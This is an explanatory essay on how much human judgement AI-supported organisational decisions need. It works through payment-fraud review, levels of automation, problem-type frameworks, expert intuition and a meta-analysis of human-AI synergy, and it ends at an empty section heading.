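# How much human judgement AI-supported decisions need in organisations: problem type, time available and the interpretation of model outputs

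## Where a person can stand in an AI-supported decision

Organisations use AI to help them decide which payments to stop, whom to lend to, which applicants to interview and which patients to see first. Usually a model supplies a score, a label, a recommendation, a draft or a finished analysis (the *model output*), and then a person or a fixed rule turns it into an action. The *degree of human involvement* is how much of the decision people keep. It ranges from a person deciding every case, with the model output as one piece of information among others, to people writing the rules in advance and never seeing an individual case. An organisation sets this degree, deliberately or not, for each kind of decision in which it uses AI.

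Engineers had to divide work between people and machines long before machine learning. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) describes how a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system in 1951, compared what people and machines do well. It listed speed and consistency as strengths of machines, and coping with variation as a strength of people. Critics objected that such a list treats the two as substitutes and so gives engineers a reason, possibly a bad one, to replace the person. The list also treats a decision as a single task, although most decisions have several steps and a person can take part in any of them.

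### One payment, from data to later review

When a bank checks a suspicious payment to an account the customer has never paid before, its software first gathers data on the amount, the time, the customer's history and any available information about the receiving account. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this process for Pix, the instant-payment system of Brazil's central bank. In Pix, the sender's bank can look up the receiving account's age, its recent payments and any fraud markers that other banks have put on it.

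*Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes how retail banks handle possible payment fraud. A model turns the data into a fraud-risk score, and rules use that score and the bank's commercial aims to determine whether the payment is accepted, declined or sent for manual review. A doubtful payment triggers an alert to the customer, and if the customer does not answer, the case goes to a fraud specialist. Reviewing every payment is unattractive. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing such rules, points out that reviews need specialised knowledge, cost money and delay honest customers, and that analysts also make mistakes.

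Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with a large online merchant that scored every purchase from 0 to 1000 (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*). The merchant automatically approved purchases scoring under 500, which were 82.1% of the total, and automatically rejected the 3.2% scoring 617 or more. The scores between these thresholds formed the *review band*, the range within which a case is worth passing to a person. Passing it on is called *deferral*. The analyst who received the case could approve it, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer.

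An analyst looking at a score of 560 has to interpret it and put it in context. *Interpretation* is working out what the score means and how far to trust it. *Contextualisation* is relating the score to facts, aims and circumstances that the model did not have, such as a phone call in which the customer explained the purchase. An *override* is a decision by the analyst against a recommendation in the model output.

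Reviewing a Pix payment after it has been made does little for that payment, though it can improve how the bank handles the next one. The money moves within seconds, and the sending bank cannot reverse the transfer. If the victim reports the fraud, the receiving bank freezes whatever is still in the account, but often little is left. In one case from the central bank's training material, the thieves' first accounts forwarded the money two to four minutes after it arrived. In 2025 the recovery procedure returned 9% of the value in accepted claims.

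So people can act at four points along the way:

- Before any payment arrives, staff choose the data, the rules and the thresholds.
- At the moment of sending, the payer can confirm or cancel. Under the EU rules that the ECB, the euro area's central bank, summarises, payment providers must offer the payer a free check of who the payee is.
- While the payment is on hold, an analyst can release it, refuse it or escalate it.
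- After settlement, staff can try to recover the money, study what the model missed and change the rules.

### In, on and out of the loop

These positions are usually described as in, on or out of the loop. With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A person is *out of the loop* when the system acts and no one can intervene in the individual case.

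Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the image with a causal test of what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision results, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop.

By this test, the analyst reviewing a held Brazilian payment is on the loop, even though the hold makes the analyst appear to be in the loop. A bank may hold a payment for only 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in PixSim a payment that no analyst has dealt with by then settles by default. The analyst therefore has a veto with a time limit. Under one fixed rule that Zeimarani and colleagues simulated, 52% of held payments ran out of time. Scheduling the same number of staff hours to match the times when payments came in cut that to 2%.

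Being a gate does not guarantee much influence either. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort arrangements by what the person can contribute. In their example of a route planner, the driver can only accept or reject one route ("trivial monitoring"), can pick from several at the end ("endpoint action"), or can work out the trip with the machine over many exchanges ("involved interaction"). They class a simple yes or no as being on the loop, whereas Baum and Laux would put any compulsory sign-off in the loop, however routine, because nothing happens without it. The definitions above match Baum and Laux's usage, but Chiodo and colleagues have a point that an analyst who can only say yes or no has less to contribute than one who can ask for more data and change the plan.

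On-the-loop involvement also varies in timing. A supervisor can watch payments live, review last week's decisions, or set limits before the system runs and revise them as results come in. Baum and Laux count all of these as human control, though only the live supervisor can change the current payment. A purchase that scores 300 at the merchant goes through without human review because it is below the threshold of 500 that a person chose.

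Engineers may use "human in the loop" in a different sense. Baum and Laux contrast an annotator with a manager who can in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The annotator repeatedly labels the examples that a learning system selects because its predictions for them are least certain. This work shapes future versions of the model but doesn't decide anyone's case, whereas the manager decides cases and may never affect the model.

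The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace it to the remote control of machines, where information flowed from sensors to an operator and instructions flowed back to the motors. Training a model with an annotator is also a loop, since each round of labels changes the model that produces the next round of questions. In a hiring or payment decision, information comes in from many places and a decision goes out, with no such return path. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether the person is involved during training or during decision-making and, if the latter, what effect the person has. One employee can fill both roles. For example, if a bank retrains its model on its analysts' verdicts, an analyst who decides on a payment also labels an example for a later model.

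### Levels of automation

In, on and out are coarse positions. A finer scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan's later book, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and they never meant the scale as guidance for designers. Its ten levels, paraphrased here from the version in Cummings, look like this for a payment that may be fraudulent:

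| Level | What the computer does | The suspicious payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The analyst reads the raw records and decides |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | The screen lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows the two or three most suitable |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends refusal |
| 5 | Acts on the suggestion if a person approves | The refusal takes effect when the analyst clicks |
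| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | The refusal takes effect in ten minutes unless the analyst stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The analyst gets a notice of every refusal |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person on request | The analyst can look refusals up |
| 9 | Acts, and selects what to report | The software picks which refusals the analyst hears about |
| 10 | Acts entirely alone | Nobody at the bank hears of the refusal |

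Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 is different in kind from the others, although the numbering makes all ten steps look equal. When the analyst is distracted, the process stops at level 5 but continues at level 6.

A single number also does not show which part of the work the computer has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the payment check, software gathers nearly all the data and a model does most of the analysis. The analyst chooses the action for payments inside the review band, and the choice is automatic for all others. Once the analyst has chosen, software carries out the order.

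"A human makes the final decision" describes only the choosing stage. The analyst still works from data that software selected and a score that a model computed, and may have no way of noticing what is missing. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

More recent scales still focus on authority. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) distinguishes 20 levels for work with generative AI, divided by whether the person or the AI holds the right to decide. Such scales do not show whether the decisions are good, which depends partly on what "good" means for each decision.

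### Prediction and judgement

A fraud score estimates how likely it is that a payment is fraudulent. This is *prediction*, which a model can learn from past cases. Deciding whether to stop the payment also takes *judgement* about how bad each possible error would be. Past cases help estimate how bad an error would be, but somebody has to decide what counts as a loss and how much weight to give it.

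Amarasinghe and colleagues had to put explicit costs on errors to score the merchant's analysts. Accuracy alone was unsuitable because it counts a $20 mistake the same as a $2,000 one, and a missed fraud the same as a false alarm. For a purchase of value *v*, they set the cost of a missed fraud at *αv*, where *α* covers the lost goods, the card processor's surcharge and the risk that lax checks attract more thieves. They set the cost of wrongly rejecting an honest purchase at (*β* + *δλ*)*v*, where *β* is the chance of losing the sale, *δ* the chance of losing the customer, and *λ* the customer's future worth as a multiple of the present purchase. The fraud score does not determine any of these values.

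In Brazil, the average accepted fraud claim in 2025 was R$1,975, and 9% of the value is recovered, so letting such a payment through costs about R$1,800. Zeimarani and colleagues explicitly assume that wrongly blocking an honest payment does harm worth R$50 plus 2% of the amount, or about R$90 here. On those numbers, a missed fraud is about twenty times as bad as a false alarm, so it makes sense to stop some payments that are probably honest. A bank that cared more about annoying its customers would use a higher figure than R$90 and release some payments that another bank would block at the same score. Once it has both costs, a bank can calculate which scores a person should review.

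People do not have to make this judgement case by case. When the consequences of a mistake are much the same every time, managers can weigh them once and set the thresholds accordingly. When the consequences depend on facts the model doesn't have, a threshold will get some cases badly wrong, and a person who knows those facts may do better. For example, a payment might be the deposit on a house, and the sale might fall through if the money doesn't arrive tonight.

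### Whether the person helps

Adding a person to an AI-supported decision can make it worse. The person may follow the AI when it is wrong (*overreliance*) or reject it when it is right (*underreliance*). Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in general, called overreliance "misuse" and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

Suppose 100 payments land in the review band. An analyst working alone would judge 80 of them correctly, and the model alone would get 85 right. Now the analyst sees the model's recommendation before deciding:

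| | Analyst follows the model | Analyst overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (85 payments) | 77 correct decisions | 8 errors from underreliance |
| Model wrong (15 payments) | 9 errors from overreliance | 6 correct decisions |

The analyst and the model together get 83 right. This is *augmentation*, because the pair does better than the analyst alone, but not *synergy*, which requires it to do better than the model alone as well. (Doshi and Moore use "augmentation" for any arrangement in which the person holds the right to decide, whatever the results.) The analyst corrected six of the model's mistakes but changed eight of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the analyst had changed only three, the pair would have got 88 right and achieved synergy.

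Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. But counting correct answers doesn't measure how much harm each error does. If the six errors the analyst corrected were large frauds, and the eight the analyst introduced were small payments that honest customers had to send again, the bank would be right to keep the analyst.

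### The two questions behind the choice

The *problem type* covers the features of a decision that bear on who should make it, such as the stakes, whether anyone can undo the result or check the answer, and how much relevant information the model lacks. The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, advises fitting oversight to the context and the level of risk, with lighter arrangements for low-risk uses. Cummings puts more weight on uncertainty, arguing that the case for human judgement grows stronger as situations become harder to specify in advance.

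The *time budget* runs from the moment a decision is called for to the moment it must take effect. A short one can rule out an arrangement that would otherwise suit the problem type. A Brazilian bank has at least half an hour to send a doubtful payment to an analyst. In the EU, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, an instant payment in euros must be processed so that the money can reach the payee within ten seconds.

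## Which kinds of problem need more human judgement

When there is time for a person to take part, an organisation still has to work out whether the problem needs human judgement. People were sorting decisions with this in mind long before machine learning. In 1960 the organisational theorist Herbert Simon distinguished *programmed* from *non-programmed* decisions, which he meant as the two ends of a scale. A decision is programmed to the extent that it recurs and the organisation has a definite procedure for it. It is non-programmed to the extent that it is new, hard to define, or important enough to deserve its own treatment.

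In *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971), Gorry and Scott Morton replaced Simon's terms for the two ends of the range of decisions, *programmed* and *nonprogrammed*, with *structured* and *unstructured*. They wanted words that describe the problem rather than the computer.

### What makes a problem routine

Their example of a fully structured problem was stock reordering. Simon had split every decision into three phases: noticing that something needs deciding, working out possible courses of action, and choosing one. If a shop can predict its demand and delivery times and knows its costs, rules can cover all three. Software notices that stock has fallen to the reorder point, calculates the order and places it. The standard formula for the size of the order is the economic order quantity,

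*Q* = √(2*DS* / *H*),

where *D* is yearly demand, *S* the fixed cost of placing an order and *H* the cost of storing one unit for a year. A shop that sells 1,200 units a year, pays $50 per order and spends $3 a year to store each unit should order √(2 × 1,200 × 50 / 3) = 200 units at a time. If delivery takes half a month, the shop sells 50 units while it waits, so it should reorder when 50 are left, plus a safety margin. Nobody has to look at the individual order. Somebody did have to decide how large the margin should be, which depends on how much the shop minds disappointing a customer.

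Mergers and new products are at the other end, with all three phases unstructured. Gorry and Scott Morton thought a computer could only give managers data on these problems and display it usefully. Problems with one or two unstructured phases fall in between. If a problem is hard to spot but easy to fix, a person and a computer can look for it together, and the computer can do the rest.

A decision maker's seniority is a poor guide to how structured a problem is. In 1971, Gorry and Scott Morton expected simulation models to largely settle an oil company's mix of tankers and pipelines, a strategic decision. But they knew of no good automatic method for scheduling jobs on factory machines, which is a shop-floor decision.

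They also observed that problems move along the scale. Reordering was once done by a well-paid middle manager whose skill noticeably affected profits, until the formula did better on average for standard items. So calling a problem "unstructured" partly describes how well people understand it at the time. Machine learning has moved many more problems, but Simon's definition doesn't capture this change well, because a fraud model, for example, learns from past cases without anyone writing out a procedure. Whether the organisation has a procedure is therefore a weaker guide than it used to be to how much human judgement a problem needs, and whether anyone can tell that the model's answer is right matters more.

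Even an unstructured decision has parts that a model can do. Trunk, Birkel and Hartmann (2020), in *On the current state of combining human and artificial intelligence*, reviewed 55 articles and proposed a six-step process for strategic decisions under uncertainty. Here it is for a furniture maker that is thinking of selling in a new country:

| Step | Who does it | The furniture maker |
|---|---|---|
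| 1. Define the goal | People only | Directors decide whether they want growth or less dependence on the home market |
| 2. Collect information | AI for external information and recorded internal facts, people for unrecorded experience | AI gathers prices and import rules; a manager talks to a colleague who used to work there |
| 3. Interpret it | People, with support from AI | Managers work out why a competitor left |
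| 4. Determine the alternatives | AI suggests some within guidelines, people settle the list | Exporting, a local partner, or the firm's own shops |
| 5. Assign probabilities and utilities (how good or bad each outcome would be) | AI calculates, people set the final utilities | A model estimates likely sales; directors decide how bad a loss would be |
| 6. Weigh the alternatives and decide | People | The board votes |

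For operational decisions, Trunk and colleagues would give the third step to AI as well.

In *Contingent Views on AI Adoption in Organizational Decision Making*, a thesis that compares such processes, Carpanese suggests that computing has advanced so far since 2020 that AI could outperform people at the last two steps too. That is plausible for the probabilities, but more computing power doesn't settle how much the directors should mind losing money. The second step has certainly changed, because language models can now read the emails and meeting notes that record a lot of experience. The remaining obstacle at that step is trust, since a colleague may tell a manager over lunch what they would never put in writing.

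In RealKM's *Combining human and artificial intelligence for organizational decision-making under uncertainty*, Bruce Boyes objects that the six steps run in a straight line, whereas complex decisions return to earlier steps. For example, the directors may want a different goal once the managers learn why the competitor left. Simon had made much the same point about the three phases, each of which contains smaller decisions with phases of their own. The table therefore seems more useful as a division of kinds of work than as a fixed sequence. Trunk and colleagues add that AI can amplify existing faults in how an organisation makes decisions, and they conclude that people have more responsibility when they use it.

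### Who goes first and who decides

A division by steps leaves open how a person and a model should combine their views when both could do the same step. Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, compare people and AI on five factors:

- how specific the search space is, meaning how precisely someone must define in advance what counts as a possible answer
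- how well people can interpret the process and its outcome
- how many alternatives there are
- how fast the decision must be
- how replicable it should be, so that the same case gets the same answer.

According to Carpanese's account of the article, full delegation to AI suits decisions with a specific search space, many alternatives, little time and a need for consistency, provided that accuracy matters more than an explanation. The examples are dynamic pricing and fraud detection.

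The other structures keep a person involved. In an AI-first sequence, the model cuts a long list down to a short one and a person chooses from it. This makes it possible to consider more candidates than a person could read through, but the person never sees a good candidate that the model has discarded. In a human-first sequence, people pick a few candidates and the model evaluates them using more data than people could process. In the last structure, people and the model make separate assessments, which are combined by majority vote or a weighted average. Shrestha and colleagues cite Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm that gave an algorithm called VITAL a role like a board member's. The algorithm mainly assessed quantitative data, while the human members concentrated on matters such as ethics and reputation.

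Combining votes improves accuracy only if the voters make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always err on the same cases, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single judge.

Carpanese applies these structures to two companies that want to buy others. A manufacturer plans one or two large acquisitions, has never made one before and cares about culture and long-term fit. People should go first in this case, and the model should then test their shortlist against financial and market data. A technology company wants to buy dozens of small AI start-ups quickly, from hundreds of candidates, and each deal carries little risk. In this case the model should go first. A single policy for all acquisitions would therefore be wrong for one of the two companies.

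The same is true of fraud detection, even within a single firm. The online merchant with the review band used either full delegation or an AI-first sequence for the same type of decision, depending on the score.

The five factors do not include the harm a wrong decision does. A lender has well-defined criteria, thousands of applicants and good reason to treat like cases alike, all of which favour delegating the decision to AI. Only interpretability favours human judgement, but to an applicant who loses a house because of a mistake, the loss matters more than how hard the process was to follow.

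### Stakes, complexity and reversibility

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, put harm at the centre. They sort tasks by risk, meaning the consequences of an error, and by complexity, which covers ambiguity and mental effort. That makes nine cells:

| | Low complexity | Moderate complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | AI acts alone (routine leave requests) | AI does part of the work and people check now and then (standard reports) | AI offers ideas and people refine them (brainstorming) |
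| Intermediate risk | AI assists, with safeguards and human oversight (basic financial transactions) | It depends: AI screens first, gives a second opinion, or stays out | AI proposes options and people decide (marketing strategy) |
| High risk | People oversee closely, with fail-safes (dispensing medication) | AI flags anomalies, people interpret them and decide (financial auditing) | People lead and AI challenges their reasoning (medical diagnosis) |

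In Afroogh and colleagues' matrix of risk and complexity, higher risk calls for more human oversight, while higher complexity moves the initiative from AI to people. Where both are high, AI takes an "adversarial" role, in which it looks for flaws in a judgement that a person has already formed. Afroogh and colleagues also allow people's preferences to override the matrix. For example, a parent may want to read the bedtime story even if a machine could do it well.

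The middle cell is unusual and rests on healthcare research by Dai and Singh, who concluded that AI should screen low-risk patients before a specialist sees them and give a second opinion on high-risk patients afterwards. For some intermediate-risk patients, whose cases were the most uncertain, they found it best not to use AI at all. Afroogh and colleagues extend this to other fields, yet they also write that nothing justifies leaving AI out completely. These two positions contradict each other, and a result about patient pathways is weak evidence for a rule about, for example, inspecting bridges.

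The matrix also combines the severity of errors with how easily they can be reversed, rating a task as low-risk if its errors are minor and easy to reverse. An organisation should consider the two separately, because a large reversible error and a smaller permanent one call for different arrangements, even if they seem about equally bad. Reviewing decisions the next morning may be enough when the error is reversible, but when it is permanent, involving a person is of little use unless they act before the decision takes effect.

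In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a white paper from a workshop on the future of work, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) argue that the boundary between person and AI should depend on whether a qualified person can inspect the output and see that it is wrong, whether someone can correct an error before it does serious harm, and what happens if the decision is wrong, late or hard to contest. They say people should keep more authority where the task involves setting goals, interpreting ambiguous evidence or determining how others will use the result.

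Wu and colleagues give the example of a social survey with an AI interviewer. Researchers define the purpose, write the core questions, set the weights and decide the final coding of answers. The AI rephrases questions, asks follow-ups and makes a first pass at the coding. Because the AI rewords questions, it is part of the measuring instrument, and a researcher who only signs off the results cannot know what respondents were asked. Wu and colleagues want researchers to inspect the path each interview took and do the initial coding themselves.

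The easiest tasks to delegate are frequent, well defined and checkable, but junior staff learn to recognise bad answers by doing them. An organisation that sorts tasks one at a time could therefore delegate each one sensibly and find ten years later that nobody can review the remaining tasks. For this reason, Wu and colleagues count a redesigned workflow as augmentation only if it meets six conditions, which is a stricter definition than doing better than the person alone. Organisations can assess three of these at the start: there must still be a gain after counting the time people spend on checking and repairs, people must be able to detect errors and override the AI, and someone must answer for mistakes and know the fallback. The other three take years to observe. Staff must go on learning, entry-level jobs must still lead to more senior roles, and the work must remain worth doing.

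### Adding up the reasons

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) tried to score these considerations at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*. They drew 18 criteria from the literature, covering the task, the effects on workers and the reasons for wanting AI. Several have not been mentioned so far, including whether the task relies on unwritten knowledge, whether workers need the same skills for other work and whether they enjoy the task.

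An answer that favoured automation scored 0, one that favoured keeping a person involved scored 2, and one that favoured *collaboration*, a long exchange in which each side builds on the other's contributions, scored 4. The researchers weighted the answers and added them up. They used interviews with 24 experts to score nine tasks from three kinds of scientific work:

- Photographing biological specimens scored 16, which they read as a case for automation.
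- Five tasks scored between 24 and 30, including transcribing specimen labels and judging whether a protein had formed crystals. In these, AI would support a person who decides.
- Three tasks scored 35 and looked best suited to collaboration. One was choosing the next experimental conditions for a protein that had crystallised poorly, where experts can't predict what will work. The others were identifying genes and working out what they do.

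The ranking looks sensible, but the scoring is not very reliable. When two researchers rated the same task separately, they gave opposite answers on about 20% of the scores and differed by a smaller step on another 15%. Adding the scores can also hide a serious objection to automation. Photographing specimens was the only task that scored as suitable for automation, even though the researchers rated it as one of only three high-stakes tasks and gave stakes triple weight. Irons and colleagues themselves doubt that adding the scores is valid, because an ethical reason to keep a person involved may rule out full automation whatever the other answers are. They suggest that the criteria may be more useful as a guide to what developers should find out.

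### When an expert's intuition deserves weight

All these schemes send the hard cases to people, but people are not necessarily good at them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when experts' intuition is reliable. Kahneman and Klein started from opposing views and were surprised by how much they agreed.

Klein studied commanders of firefighting companies. They usually thought of a single course of action, imagined how it would unfold and, if it seemed to work, carried it out. They could do this because more than ten years' experience had given them a large stock of patterns to recognise. Other researchers in the same tradition studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew. Through careful interviews about particular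 incidents, the researchers identified a set of cues the nurses had used, some of which were not in the medical literature.

Kahneman's tradition goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 comparisons between human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas. The formulas predicted better in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. One reason is that a formula weighs information the same way every time, as a later study by Goldberg shows. Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from the results of a personality test, and built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test's scales. On new cases, the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, although it contained no medical knowledge beyond the clinician's own.

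Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition deserves weight when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the person has had the opportunity to learn those regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that this learning requires immediate and accurate feedback. Collins, in *Expertise*, contrasts the stock market, where prices should already reflect any public cue, with chess and poker. Poker is regular but still uncertain, so a good player loses many hands but wins over time.

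An expert's confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of certainty persisted.

This makes the case for human judgement less straightforward than the classifications suggest. Models also learn well in regular environments with prompt feedback, provided that someone has recorded the data. An expert's intuition therefore adds most when the expert can perceive something that the records lack, as the nurses could. The novel decisions at the unstructured end of Simon's scale tend to lack both regularity and prompt feedback. A board, for example, enters few new markets during its members' careers and waits years for each result. The board should still make that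 decision, since the aims are its own and a model may have little relevant data either. But its members' hunches deserve much less weight than a nurse's. The members would do better to write down their assumptions, look at how similar ventures fared and try something small first.

### Six questions and four decisions

Six questions cover most of what these schemes have in common. The table shows the answers for four decisions: reordering stock, granting a loan, deciding whether to investigate a report that a child is at risk, and entering a new market.

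| Question | Stock reordering | Loan | Child-protection referral | New market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check the answer? | Yes, within weeks | Only for loans granted, after months or years | Poorly, because harm can stay hidden | After years, and only for the option chosen |
| Is an error reversible? | Usually, with the next order | Partly: the lender can reconsider a refusal | Often not | A trial is, a factory hardly |
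| What is at stake? | A little money | The lender's money, the applicant's home or business | A child's safety, a family's life together | Much of the firm's capital |
| Does relevant information lie outside the data? | Sometimes, such as a planned promotion | Sometimes, such as a new job | Often, such as what a caller was reluctant to say | A great deal |
| Are the aims disputed? | Rarely | Somewhat: profit against access to credit | Yes: safety against intrusion | Yes: growth against risk |
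| Is the case unlike past ones? | Rarely | In a minority of applications | Often in some important way | Almost always |

Each worrying answer calls for a different kind of human involvement, so the answers should not simply be counted up. If people dispute the aims, someone with authority has to settle them, but can often do so once, in a policy. If an error would be permanent and serious, a person should have to approve the decision before it takes effect, not just be able to stop the system. If relevant information lies outside the data, the person needs a way to obtain it, and a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs is of little use. If the case is unlike past ones, the model's past accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy here, and someone has to notice the difference before relying on the output.

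People can check some AI outputs right away, but can check others only once the outcome is known. A lawyer can compare an AI's summary of a contract with the contract and know within the hour whether it is right, so a person can catch errors one by one. When a model predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, a person can at best check the inputs and the reasoning, and the lender has to learn from outcomes whether the model or the person predicts better.

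For *stock reordering*, people can set the rules in advance and let software place the orders. They need to step in when they know something that the sales history doesn't contain, such as a promotion planned for next month. Capping the size of each automatic order removes most of the remaining risk.

*Loan decisions* fall between the extremes. Most applications resemble thousands of earlier ones, and a model can assess them more consistently than a group of loan officers. Human judgement is useful in borderline and unusual cases, particularly when a phone call could explain a gap in the record. But lenders learn which of their borrowers default and never whether the people they refused would have repaid. An officer who has refused applicants for twenty years may feel expert at it without ever having found out that a refusal was wrong, and a model trained on the same records lacks the same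 information.

The case for having a person make every decision is strongest for the *child-protection referral*. Both kinds of error can do lasting harm, the caller's account may matter more than anything in the database, and people reasonably disagree about how much intrusion into families a given risk justifies. Yet the screener's intuition is doubtful by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because a screener who closes a case and hears nothing more can't tell whether the child is safe or suffering unseen. This is a reason to give the screener a statistical score and a second reader as well as the final say.

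*Entering a new market* is also a decision for people to make, but for other reasons. The firm seldom has to decide within the hour, it has few alternatives, and the largest question is what it wants. AI can do much of the data collection, estimation and simulation. The directors can also change the problem type by first exporting to one city, which turns an irreversible decision into a reversible one and gives them feedback within months.

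### Disagreements and missing tests

Under all the classifications, software can make low-stakes, routine, reversible decisions, and people should make grave, novel ones. The classifications differ most on uncertainty. Cummings argued that more uncertain situations need more human judgement, and Irons and colleagues built the same view into their scoring. Meehl's and Goldberg's findings suggest the opposite, because people are inconsistent when cues are weak and noisy, while a simple formula is consistent.

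I think the disagreement mostly dissolves once the two kinds of uncertainty are kept apart.

A person can reduce some uncertainty by asking about facts, such as whether the applicant really has a new job. Other uncertainty comes from events that nobody can foresee, such as a recession in which the applicant loses that job. In those cases a person mostly adds noise, and a consistent estimate is the better basis for the decision.

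Experiments have tested very little of this. *An experimental validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton framework* (1989) reports a laboratory study with MBA students. The study firmly supported the assumption that different types of system need different kinds of information, but how well the students recognised those differences also depended on their cognitive style and on how the researchers presented the material. It did not test whether managers decide better when they sort their problems using the framework.

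Later work has not filled the gap. Of 27 publications that Carpanese found on fitting AI to the circumstances of a decision, 12 were theoretical, 7 were qualitative studies such as interviews, 5 reported practitioners' experience and only 3 were quantitative. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) also simulated the people in their study, *Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation*, and found that AI typically replaces people on tasks that divide into separate modules, though the two sometimes complement each other.

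Afroogh and colleagues leave validating their nine-cell matrix to future research. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues in support of their approach, but the experiments in that review did not compare the nine cells. Irons and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine tasks went better in the recommended mode. Wu and colleagues propose a pilot to compare a fixed questionnaire, a human interviewer and an AI interviewer, but report no pilot results.

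Kahneman and Klein's conditions have the strongest support because they draw on decades of research into how accurate experts are, though most of that research concerns people working without AI. An organisation could test a classification directly by randomly assigning cases of one type of decision to the recommended arrangement or to another, and comparing the consequences of the errors.

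## When adding a person improves the result

Few studies have tested whether sorting decisions by problem type improves them, but many have compared people, AI and the two together on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, pooled these comparisons in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They included only experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. This left 106 experiments from 74 papers. Many experiments tested several versions of a task, so there were 370 comparisons, or *effect sizes*.

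### How the meta-analysis measured synergy

Some experiments counted correct answers, while others measured errors or rated quality. To put these on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread between participants:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *S*

Here *M*₁ is the average score of person and AI together, *M*₂ is the average score it is compared with, and *S* is the standard deviation. *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. Suppose people get 70% of answers right alone and 75% with AI, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in both groups. In a large sample, *g* is then about 5/10 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

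For augmentation, *M*₂ is the score of the person alone. For synergy, it is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. The main results were:

| Comparison | Effect sizes | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all tasks | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
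| Synergy, creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where the person was better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them, person or AI, did alone. The AI was the better of the two in about two thirds of the comparisons, so working with it raised people's scores, but not to the level it achieved alone.

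To act on this, an organisation has to know whether the person or the AI performs better alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Results also varied widely around the average, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular workplace. Of the 315 comparisons that scored decisions by accuracy, 44% showed synergy. The figure for augmentation may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger gains, which can happen when journals prefer positive results.

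In *decision tasks*, participants chose from a set of options or gave a number. In *creation tasks*, they produced open-ended work, such as a text. Results were significantly better for creation tasks than for decision tasks, but the confidence interval for creation tasks includes zero, so the data don't establish synergy there. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need insight with routine parts that AI can fill in, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

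Relative skill may be another reason for the advantage of creation tasks. In these tasks, people with AI outperformed the AI alone by 1.07 and the person alone by only 0.52, which suggests that the AI alone usually did worse than the person alone. If so, this advantage may shrink as models get better at writing.

### Hotel reviews and birds

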